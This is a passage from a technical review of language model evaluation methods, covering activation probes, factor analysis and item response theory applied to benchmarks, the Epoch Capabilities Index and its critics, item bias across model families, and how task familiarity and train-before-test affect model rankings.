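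To test whether the model used the difference, they also pushed its activations from the average for one kind of reasoning towards the average for another. The reported p-value of 0.286, or (5 + 1)/(20 + 1), means that 5 of 20 random pushes had at least as much effect. This gives no sign that the model used the difference, although a comparison this small could miss a weak effect.

Classifiers that separate true statements from false ones have similar problems. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier classifiers of this kind failed on negated statements. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) identifies negation, hedging and length as cues to the right answer in truthfulness benchmarks, and reports that relying on them can lead to poor predictions of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models contain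 some signals of truth that work across all subjects and others that work only in one. If so, a classifier that works on capitals may not work on chemistry, and researchers have to test it there.

### Evidence that survives misleading items

Activation classifiers can also do better than is possible from the wording alone. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) labelled user requests by whether they need outside information, whether they need processing beyond a simple lookup, and whether they change anything in the world. They trained classifiers on four models' activations for 1,600 requests, and baselines on the text of the same requests. They then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One request said how many cables were listed in a report called "Current Stock", then asked for that number. The title suggests a search of live data, but the request already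 contains the answer.

On these misleading requests, the activation classifiers got all three labels right 58–62% of the time, compared with 36–39% for the text-only baselines. The activations therefore contained information beyond the cues these baselines could learn. Misleading wording still reduced the classifiers' accuracy, which had been 92.5–94.8% on the main test.

When Choo and colleagues asked the models for the labels directly, the models got all three right on only 54–69% of the main test. Choo and colleagues describe the labels as information that the models contain but don't reliably express. However, the classifiers had learned from 1,600 examples, and the prompt gave the models only definitions and four examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the classifiers and the prompted model was 1.2 points on whether a request changes anything in the world and 18.5 points on whether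 it needs outside information. The definition of outside information excludes anything the model already knows from training, so the models may have had trouble applying an unfamiliar definition. Choo and colleagues didn't test whether the models use this information when choosing a tool.

### Whether the result belongs to the model

A classifier may succeed by using information that any similar model would also contain. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the activations for a question to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. On full test sets, classifiers using another model's activations usually did about as well as those using the model's own. This could be because some questions are harder for every model. Pairs of models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of the factual questions.

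Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. In this subset, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. The activations seem to carry some information about what a particular model can recall, but much less than the accuracy on a full test set suggests. *Inside-Out* avoids part of this problem because it compares answers to the same question, so the difficulty of the question doesn't vary.

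Comparisons between models can also depend on the prompts that produced the activations. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined a method for measuring whether a model registers that it is being tested. Researchers average the activations for prompts that announce a test, subtract the average for prompts that suggest ordinary use, and score how well the difference separates new prompts of the two kinds. Noël wrote six versions of each kind, which made 36 pairs, and used the same task text in all of them.

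Across four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the correlation between size and score ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the pair of prompts. A researcher who used a single pair could have concluded either that larger models register tests more strongly or that they register them less strongly. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Four models is a small sample, but two other model families also gave correlations in both directions. The usual test set is also flawed, because a classifier given only the words of its prompts separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUC of 0.993.

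Noël studied a method that takes a difference of averages instead of training a classifier. A classifier trained on varied prompts might be more stable. With the untrained method, the ranking of the models changes with the prompt, so adding test items would hardly make the comparison more reliable. Noël estimates that a reliable ranking would need about nine pairs of prompts, even if the models differ as much as published scores suggest.

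## Estimating one latent ability from many tests

A single test score reflects the format, the prompt and the choice of items as well as the model's ability. An evaluator with scores from many tests can look for what they have in common, hoping that each test has different flaws. Psychologists do this with human test scores. People with a large vocabulary tend to have good memory and spatial skills too, and *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation among tests of human ability at about 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists call this pattern of consistently positive correlations a positive manifold.

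The correlations are higher for language models. Epoch AI compared model rankings on 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's mathematics score therefore predicts its coding rank nearly as well as a score on another coding test does.

Epoch warns that these figures depend on which models are included. Models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, which raises the correlations. Someone choosing between two current models needs the lower correlation found among models released around the same time. Suppose scores on two benchmarks each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.3 among models released in the same year. If progress over the years adds a shared variance of 3 to both benchmarks, the correlation across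 all years is (0.3 + 3)/(1 + 3), or about 0.83.

### From correlations to an estimate

The simplest factor model explains each test score by one ability:

score = loading × ability + error

A test's loading is how strongly its score depends on the ability, and its error is everything else that affects the score. If scores and ability are on a standard scale and the errors on different tests are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. An evaluator can therefore calculate the loadings from these correlations without observing the ability. Suppose test 1 correlates 0.72 with test 2 and 0.63 with test 3, and tests 2 and 3 correlate 0.56. The square of test 1's loading is then 0.72 × 0.63/0.56 = 0.81, so its loading is 0.9. The loadings of tests 2 and 3 are 0.8 and 0.7.

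The ability estimate is a weighted sum of the scores. The best weights are proportional to loading/(1 − loading²), which gives 4.7, 2.2 and 1.4 here, so test 1 counts more than three times as much as test 3. The main weakness of this method is that it assumes the errors are unrelated. If all three tests are multiple choice, skill at using the answer options will raise all three scores and be counted as part of the ability.

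With several abilities, the equation becomes x = Lf + e, where x is a model's list of scores, f its list of abilities, L a table of loadings and e the errors. In exploratory factor analysis, software estimates every loading freely. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides in advance which tests depend on which abilities and sets the other loadings to zero. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. It has no error term, so variation specific to one test can end up in the ability estimates.

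### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory is a family of statistical models for single items rather than whole tests. The simplest one gives the chance of a right answer as

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the respondent's ability and b is the item's difficulty. A model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance on an item with b = 0 and a 27% chance on one with b = 2. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. To fit the equation, software looks for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable.

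Only the difference between θ and b affects the prediction. If an evaluator adds 10 to every ability and every difficulty, the same model has θ = 11, the items have b = 10 and b = 12, and the chances are still 73% and 27%, so the zero point is arbitrary. Most versions also multiply θ − b by a slope, a, which is larger for items that separate stronger from weaker models more sharply. Doubling every θ and b while halving every a leaves the predictions unchanged, so the size of the unit is also arbitrary. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) sets the zero point and the unit by keeping the average ability close to 0 and the standard deviation close to 1.

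A third number, c, allows for guessing:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

On a four-option item with c = 0.25 and a = 1, the model's chance of answering the harder item correctly rises from 27% to 45%. Land and Bikel add a fourth number, a ceiling on how often even the strongest models give the reference answer. They used it to find mistakes in the answer keys of seven benchmarks. For each item, they compared a curve with a ceiling of 1 to one with a ceiling of 0, under which stronger models match the key less often. Excluding items with no clear best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had a wrong key, according to labels that GPT-5.4 assigned after seeing several strong models' judgements.

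### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory can compare models that took different tests, provided that the tests overlap. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to whole benchmarks, and their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Their equation is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as before, called the logistic curve.

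Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. A model then scores 88% when its ability is two units above a benchmark's difficulty, and 50% when the two are equal. Model X scores 88% on benchmark A and 50% on benchmark B, so its ability is two units above A's difficulty and equal to B's. Model Y never took A, but it scores 88% on B. Y's ability is therefore two units above X's and four above A's difficulty, and the equation predicts that Y would score 98% on A. Y's score on a harder benchmark would place that benchmark on the same scale, and repeating this with stronger models extends the scale to tests on which X would score about 0%.

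Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, and chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI now stretches and shifts the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

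One number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation explains on average 81% of the variation. The capability estimates also track a measure from outside the benchmark data. The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A straight-line fit between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon had an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit. The median R² for individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

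The method has several acknowledged weaknesses. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, although it adds no information. Flaws in the scores also affect the estimates, and some scores come from developers who may have picked their best results. To limit this, Epoch runs some benchmarks itself and collects other scores from independent leaderboards. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so the method probably overestimates how hard they are.

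Estimates also become less precise near the top of a benchmark's score range. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates, with a simplified version of the index, that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath would place a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4, because the curve is nearly flat there, so a small change in score corresponds to a large change in capability.

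### Whether capability has a unit

Ho and colleagues use their scale to estimate that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and that the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. These figures are meaningful only if a unit is the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale, as a degree is for temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI has this property.

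His first reason is that the distances depend on the assumed curve. On the logistic curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 is one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% is two. If scores rose in a straight line with capability instead, the second rise would be only 1.65 times the first (38 points against 23). The two kinds of curve fit almost equally well, so the data don't show which is right. Lewis notes that in Epoch's own comparison the logistic curve had an R² of 0.864 and a straight line with a floor and a ceiling had 0.868. He considers this a minor problem for the overall picture, because ECI scores correlate about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order.

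He is more worried about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, the data can rank models but can't show how far apart they are. The tests also change as models improve, because designers build new benchmarks to separate current models. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. Many of them tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers began to release models trained to reason. The apparent acceleration in 2024 could come partly from this change in the tests.

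Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, because a real acceleration that the index measured correctly would fit the same data. The evidence for the acceleration isn't strong either. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, the method found one 38% of the time on average.

Even if the curves were known, a unit of ability would still be defined by success on test questions. In the simplest item response model, where all slopes are equal, one more unit always multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. Lewis compares two people who score six and four out of ten on a mathematics test. The first is probably better at mathematics, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better.

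Different measures of the same models can also make progress look very different. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire time horizon. When Epoch launched the ECI, a doubling of the time horizon corresponded to roughly 5 points, so the same update would add about 6 or 7 points on the ECI, where GPT-5 scores 150.

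One reader replied to Lewis that the two measures express the same thing in different units, so steady progress on one and exponential progress on the other don't conflict. Lewis agrees about the measures but asks which of them, if either, rises in proportion to capability. Another reader pointed out that temperature once had the same problem. Different kinds of thermometer agreed only at the points where their makers had calibrated them to agree, and engineers got by with models that predicted the outcomes they needed. Lewis accepts the comparison but notes that AI has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling of water. A third reader wrote that "basically everyone who works on the metrics" agrees with Lewis.

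A good fit to benchmark scores supports using the ECI to rank models and to predict scores they haven't yet received. It can't establish Epoch's claim that a 10-point jump should, in theory, be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. So claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down need more support, such as the same change appearing on a fixed set of tests. Epoch also grants that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the ECI.

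### What the common factor is

A factor model finds whatever makes scores rise and fall together. This may not be a capability, as the file size example showed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, argues that the main factor existing methods find is largely a proxy for model size.

Kearns describes two earlier factor analyses. Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models on 34 tasks and found three factors. The most important, which they called comprehension, correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters (its adjustable numbers). Ilić and Gignac started with abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the account of human abilities that Freiesleben would use for reasoning. They couldn't get an acceptable fit when they assigned tests to those abilities. They got one with a general factor behind every test, plus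 a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, and model size explained about a quarter of the variation in that factor.

Computer scientists came to a similar result from scaling laws, which describe how a model's error in predicting text falls as developers increase its size, data and computation. Owen predicted benchmark scores directly from the computation used in training, c:

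score = σ(β log c + α)

Ruan and colleagues replaced log c with a short list of capabilities, s, that they estimated from other benchmark scores:

score ≈ σ(β·s + α), with s ≈ t log c + v

The values of t and v are the same for all models in a family, such as Llama 3.1. These are called observational scaling laws because researchers can fit them to published results instead of training new models. Ruan and colleagues used principal components of seven benchmarks as the capabilities, and predicted stronger models' performance on complex tasks more accurately than earlier scaling laws did. Their first component accounted for about 80% of the variation, and Kearns suspects that it too mainly reflects size.

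Kearns tested this with the scores of 4,395 openly available models from a public leaderboard on 19 reasoning and language tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. In an ordinary five-factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Model size predicted that factor with an R² of 0.474. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted. Size therefore explains much, but far from all, of what the tasks have in common.

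Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, lets size affect the capabilities and the capabilities affect the scores:

B′ = L[w log n] + E

Here n is each model's number of parameters, w is how strongly each capability depends on size, L is the table of loadings and E is error. Each model's capability is w log n plus an amount specific to that model. B′ is the table of scores after correcting for guessing and applying a transformation that turns the S-curve into a straight line. On a two-option task, for example, a score of 75% becomes 0 because it is halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

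The table compares this model with an ordinary factor model fitted to the same transformed scores. CFI and RMSEA measure how well each model reproduces the correlations between tasks. AIC and BIC reward a model for making the data probable and penalise it for each estimated parameter. AIC is 2d − 2 ln ℓ and BIC is d ln m − 2 ln ℓ, where d is the number of estimated parameters, m is the sample size and ℓ is the probability of the data under the model.

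| | Ordinary factors | Factors that depend on size |
|---|---|---|
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| AIC (lower is better) | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC (lower is better) | 222,703 | 219,439 |
| Shares of the three largest factors | 41%, 37%, 14% | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The 72% factor disappeared because the scores were transformed. The last row of the table shows that it is also gone from the ordinary model, which contains no information about size. The choice of curve therefore determines here whether there seems to be one large ability or two, though Lewis thought it mattered only for fine detail. Kearns concludes from the factor's disappearance and the lower AIC and BIC that the general factor was an illusion created by size. The lower AIC and BIC show that knowing a language model's size helps to predict its scores, but that would also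 be true if size were a cause of a real general ability.

Kearns also tested whether the capabilities carry over to new tasks. He left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated capabilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest-scoring 80% of models on the left-out task to predict the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for size alone. Capabilities estimated from other tasks clearly predict scores better than size does, which is some evidence that they reflect more than size.

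The structured model's advantage over observational scaling laws is less certain. It did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but it would do at least that well 18% of the time if each task were decided by a coin flip. About 70% of the difference in average error comes from a single task about sequences of events. Kearns reports that the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.637).

### One ability or several

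*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) gives a plausible reason to expect a single dominant ability in language models. Developers first train all of them to predict text from the internet, and the paper suggests that this shared objective outweighs the effects of later training. If so, models that get one item right should be more likely to get any other item right, and items that break this pattern are probably faulty. When items were ranked by how much they broke the pattern, a known faulty item ranked as more suspicious than a sound one 86–91% of the time on three benchmarks.

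That success shows that performance on most items rises together, but several abilities that improve together would produce the same pattern. This is especially likely when the models span a wide range. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found strong positive correlations across 14 benchmarks, but its 39 models dated from 2019 to 2025, a period in which almost every ability improved.

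Researchers who look beyond the first dimension find others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one dimension fits its data well, but a second separates Anthropic's Claude models, which are relatively strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) divides benchmark performance into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, agentic capabilities and older question-answering tests. Four of its ten runs reached a somewhat different solution, so the data don't fully determine the four axes. The number of factors also depends on which tests are included. The *ADELE technical blog* makes this point about the three factors of Burnell and colleagues and the single general factor of Ilić and Gignac, and notes that psychologists took decades to assemble tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence.

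Planning is a case where researchers have looked for several abilities inside what most people treat as one. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested 11 open models on 1,040 planning problems of eight kinds. The models answered directly, reasoned step by step, or kept notes in files. The researchers compared three explanations of the results. In the first, a model has one planning ability. In the second, it has two, and strength in one makes up for weakness in the other:

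P(correct) = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d)

In the third, a problem has a separate difficulty for each ability, and the model must succeed at both:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

If a model has θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = −1 and a problem's difficulties are all 0, the second formula gives the model an 88% chance of solving the problem. The third gives it a 26% chance, because the weaker ability limits the result.

The third explanation predicted held-out answers best. It gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of 72%, compared with 70% for a single ability (held-out losses of 0.3249 and 0.3571). Its AIC was also lower, at 20,978 compared with 21,245. The second explanation hardly improved on a single ability. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the two abilities can't replace each other, but their formula made the result almost inevitable because it uses only the sum of θ₁ and θ₂, which is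 itself a single number. A fairer test would let each problem weight the two abilities differently.

The reported BIC is also lower for two abilities, but the gap between the reported AIC and BIC implies a sample size of nine. The 11 models, counted separately under each condition, make about 30 respondents, and with any sample size above nine the BIC would be lower for one ability.

The better evidence for two abilities is that they respond differently to the same changes. Huang and colleagues call the first operational reasoning, which covers tasks such as working out what state an action leads to. It improved strongly with model size and with step-by-step reasoning. The second, structural enumeration, covers tasks such as finding which states can be reached, and it stayed about the same. When the researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of reachable states, its accuracy on one such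 task rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. Its estimated structural enumeration ability also rose, but its estimated operational reasoning ability did not clearly change.

The second ability may still partly reflect task format. On the hardest of its tasks, models reasoning step by step got 69% right when they chose among options and about 3% when they had to write the answer. What the analysis calls enumeration could therefore partly be the ability to produce a complete and exact answer. The largest models in the study had 27 billion parameters, so the second ability could also begin to improve in larger models.

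A single index would hide a difference like this. If most of its benchmarks depended on operational reasoning, larger models would keep scoring higher without getting better at enumeration.

### Why models are an awkward population

Psychologists usually estimate factors from a sample of separate people drawn from a larger population. Many language models on public leaderboards are instead modified copies of a few originals, so a thousand models may provide much less information than a thousand people. Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 models to 591 for this reason, and Land and Bikel chose their 114 models so that no two models' patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. Kearns kept nearly the whole leaderboard, so his effective sample is smaller than the number of models he used.

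Developers also decide which models outsiders can test. If a company releases only models that do well on its internal tests, the weak and uneven ones are missing from the data. This can raise or lower the correlations between test scores. Suppose that coding and mathematics abilities were unrelated, and that companies released any model with a high enough total score. Among the released models, those weaker in coding would tend to be stronger in mathematics, so the two abilities would appear negatively correlated.

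The population of models also changes quickly. Factors estimated from 2023 models may not describe 2026 models, which developers train differently and test on different benchmarks. Including models from many years gives a larger sample, but it reintroduces the inflated correlations that Epoch warns about.

People most want to compare the newest and strongest models, but there are few of them. An AI benchmark can have thousands of items and only a few dozen models, whereas a test for people may have thousands of respondents. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models in their data were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress at the rate the study estimated. When models are that close, the choice of benchmarks can easily change their order.

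## Comparing models when the same test measures them differently

Item response theory usually gives each item a single difficulty for all models. But an item can be harder for some models than for others that are just as capable. For example, a word problem about cricket scores may be easier for a model trained on many Indian newspapers than for another model that is equally good at arithmetic.

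A comparison is fair if models of equal ability have an equal chance of getting each item right. In symbols, every item must satisfy

P(correct | θ, group) = P(correct | θ)

where θ is ability. The groups might be models from different developers, versions of the test in different languages, or people and models. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. When an item is easier for one group than for another of equal estimated ability, they call it differential item functioning. A difference in success rates isn't enough, because a good item should be easier for a more capable group.

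### How the mix of items decides the order

Suppose a test has two types of item, X and Y. Model A gets 80% of X and 60% of Y right, and model B gets 65% of X and 76% of Y right. If half the items are of each type, B leads by 70.5% to 70%. If 60% of the items are of type X, A leads by 72% to 69.4%. If x is the share of type X, A scores 60 + 20x and B scores 76 − 11x. The scores are equal when x = 16/31, or about 52%, so a small change in an even mix can change which model scores higher.

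The implications for the test depend on what X and Y are. If X is history and Y is chemistry, the models know different things, and an evaluator has to decide how much each subject should count. If X and Y are the same arithmetic problems in two layouts, the layout is affecting a score that is supposed to measure arithmetic.

Evaluators have to estimate ability from the same items they want to check. Checks for differential item functioning can therefore find items that favour a group more than the rest of the test does, but not an advantage the group has across the whole test. If every item were half a unit easier for one family of models, those models would score as if they had half a unit more ability, because predictions depend only on ability minus difficulty.

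### Nearly tied models

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, measured how much rankings depend on items that work differently for different families. They used the answers of thousands of openly available models to five benchmarks. The models belonged to the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families, and many different owners had uploaded them. For each item, Zheng and Yang fitted

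log-odds of a right answer = ability term + b + δ

where b is how easy the item is, and δ is how much easier or harder it is for a particular family than the other terms predict. The ability term allows for many separate abilities, up to 128 on some benchmarks. They then kept the half of the items on which δ differed least between families. They chose these items separately within each subject and level of difficulty, and weighted them so that each subject and level counted as much as before.

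They split the models' owners into two halves, chose items using one half's models, ranked the other half's models, and then swapped the halves. Using the same data for both steps could have let accidents in those models' answers affect which items were chosen. As a control, they drew 1,000 random sets with the same number of items from each subject and level.

Overall, the rankings barely changed. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the full benchmark and the selected items was 0.900 to 0.948. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. But many pairs of models from different families changed places if their original scores were within one percentage point of each other. The last column of the table shows the excess over random items when Zheng and Yang adjusted for ability by another method.

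| Benchmark | Pairs reversed, selected items | Pairs reversed, random items | Excess (points) | Excess, other adjustment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 | 23.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 | 7.5 |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 | 9.2 |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 | 12.0 |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 | 2.7 |

If the full score gave no information about which of two models would do better on the selected items, about half the pairs would reverse. MMLU-Pro pairs within a point of each other came close to that rate. Pairs with larger leads reversed less often, but among all MMLU-Pro pairs within five points, 23.6% still reversed, compared with 4.5% for random items. On WinoGrande, the selected items reversed no more of the close pairs than random items did, but random items already reversed a third of them, probably in part because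 the test has only 1,267 items.

Despite these reversals, the items Zheng and Yang left out may be fair, because the term δ contains whatever the ability term misses. If Qwen models really were better at one kind of chemistry problem and the ability term didn't capture this, those problems would seem to favour Qwen, and removing them would hide a real strength. The choice of adjustment also matters, since the other method cut the excess on MMLU from 24.4 points to 9.2.

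Zheng and Yang also looked for features shared by the items with large family differences. Two language models labelled 250 of these items and 250 similar ones for ten features, such as whether they involved space or time, but no feature was reliably more common in either group. No family gained from the selection on every benchmark. On the four affected benchmarks, even pairs of models from the same family reversed order about 10 percentage points more often with the selected items than with random ones. A difference between families can't favour one member of such a pair over the other, so part of the effect must have another cause.

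Whether or not a benchmark's items are fair, a lead of less than a point is weak evidence that one of two models is better, because the lead often depends on which items the benchmark happens to contain.

### Models that favour particular answers

The same item can be easier for one model than for another because the models favour different answers. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard. One of its tasks, Web of Lies, has 122 questions with the answer "Yes" and 128 with the answer "No". BgGPT got every "Yes" question right and every "No" question wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Each model probably gave the same answer every time, though the data show only whether each answer was right. Hebrew-Gemma scores higher, 51.2% to 48.8%, only because the task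 has six more "No" questions than "Yes" questions.

Such differences can be hard to see in a total score. A modified version of Microsoft's small Phi-3 model got 3,253 of the 5,761 items right, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B got 3,239 right. The totals differ by only 14, but exactly one of the two models was right on 2,158 items.

Luo and colleagues estimated how much of each model's score came from doing better on items with particular right answers. When they left this part out, the Phi model fell from 396th place to 814th, and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. These are extreme examples, as the median change was 61 places out of 1,348.

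The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the right one. An answer effect can include a real difference in ability, because items with different right answers may also differ in content. In a separate test of 17 models, Luo and colleagues compared rankings based on option letters with a ranking based on the text of the options. Adjusting the letter-based ranking for answer effects lowered its correlation with the text-based one from 0.980 to 0.882. To keep letter preferences from affecting a comparison, an evaluator may do better to change the answer format than to adjust the scores afterwards.

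### Familiarity with the task

Task familiarity is how much a model's training has prepared it for a test's format and style, as distinct from the capability tested. Unlike contamination, it doesn't require any of the test's items to be in the training data. A model trained on thousands of other multiple-choice questions may do better on every item in a multiple-choice test. Checks for differential item functioning can't find this kind of advantage.

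Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied its effect by comparing base models from before and after November 2023. From around that time, developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer data to the main training text, or choosing training data by its effect on benchmark scores. The 56 models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted

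accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + dN

where r is the score from random guessing, C is the computation used in training, and c is the point at which models begin to beat guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so d is the newer models' average lead at the same amount of computation. It was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more and nearly caught up with the newer ones.

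They also tried to recreate the lead by fine-tuning some older models and comparing them with the same models without fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned both groups.

| Lead, in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same models after fine-tuning all of them | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned older models over the same models without fine-tuning | 8.6 | 22.3 |
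| The same two groups after further fine-tuning of both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Practice on the task can therefore produce a lead about as large as the newer models had, and giving the models equal practice can remove it. Task familiarity is thus a plausible explanation for the newer models' lead, though other differences in training could have the same effect.

Another experiment changed only the format of the test. On ARC and HellaSwag, evaluators had usually scored a base model by which answer text it gave the highest probability, without listing the options. Newer models had no significant lead over older ones when scored this way. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, with lettered options, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Since the questions hadn't changed, the lead is more likely to come from practice with lettered options than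 from memorising the questions.

### Training every model before the test

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving all models the same practice before comparing them, an approach now called train-before-test. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried it with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. For each of the 1,464 combinations, they fine-tuned the model on the benchmark's training questions, kept the version that did best on a separate set, and ran that version on the test questions.

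The average Kendall's τ between the rankings on two benchmarks rose from 0.52 before the training to 0.76 after it, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks disagreed on average about the order of 24% of model pairs before training and 12% after. The average agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84. For NQ-Open, a set of open factual questions, average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

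After training, one component accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of the smaller components researchers find in ordinary scores reflect how much each model has practised particular tasks. That would be a problem for factor analyses that interpret those components as separate abilities.

Agreement alone doesn't show that the trained scores are more valid. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the rankings would agree more if training made every score depend more closely on model size. For base models, Zhang and colleagues found that a model's error in predicting text before fine-tuning predicted its rank afterward. This suggests that fine-tuning revealed an existing difference, but that difference could be mostly one of size. They left out six benchmarks for problems such as too many models failing to improve with training,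 so the method may work less well on benchmarks in general than on the ones they kept.

### Practice without an answer key

Train-before-test needs suitable training data, and the result can depend on which data an evaluator chooses. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on four datasets, using 1,000 examples from each. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by over 16% depending on the training dataset.

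Their alternative uses the test questions themselves but almost none of the answers. It relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The method has two stages:

1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format.
2. The model answers each test question 32 times. The most common answer counts as right, and training rewards the responses that agree with it.

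Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to several versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions scored 27.07 points higher on average than the base model. After every model went through the two stages, the gap nearly disappeared, and the base model beat some of the fine-tuned versions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the output of a much stronger model, kept its lead.

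The size of the change is uncertain because Wang and Heckel measured the scores after practice but took the scores before it from earlier papers. Different prompts, answer limits or grading could explain part of the change. This may have happened with a small Llama model, whose base version rose on MATH500 from a published 0.6% to 40.5%, while its fine-tuned version fell from a published 50.0% to 46.3%. The 0.6% score suggests that the base version had mostly failed to give answers in a form the grader could read.

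Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half to check whether training on test questions defeats the purpose of the test. The scores on the two halves were very close, so the models hadn't simply adapted to the questions they trained on.

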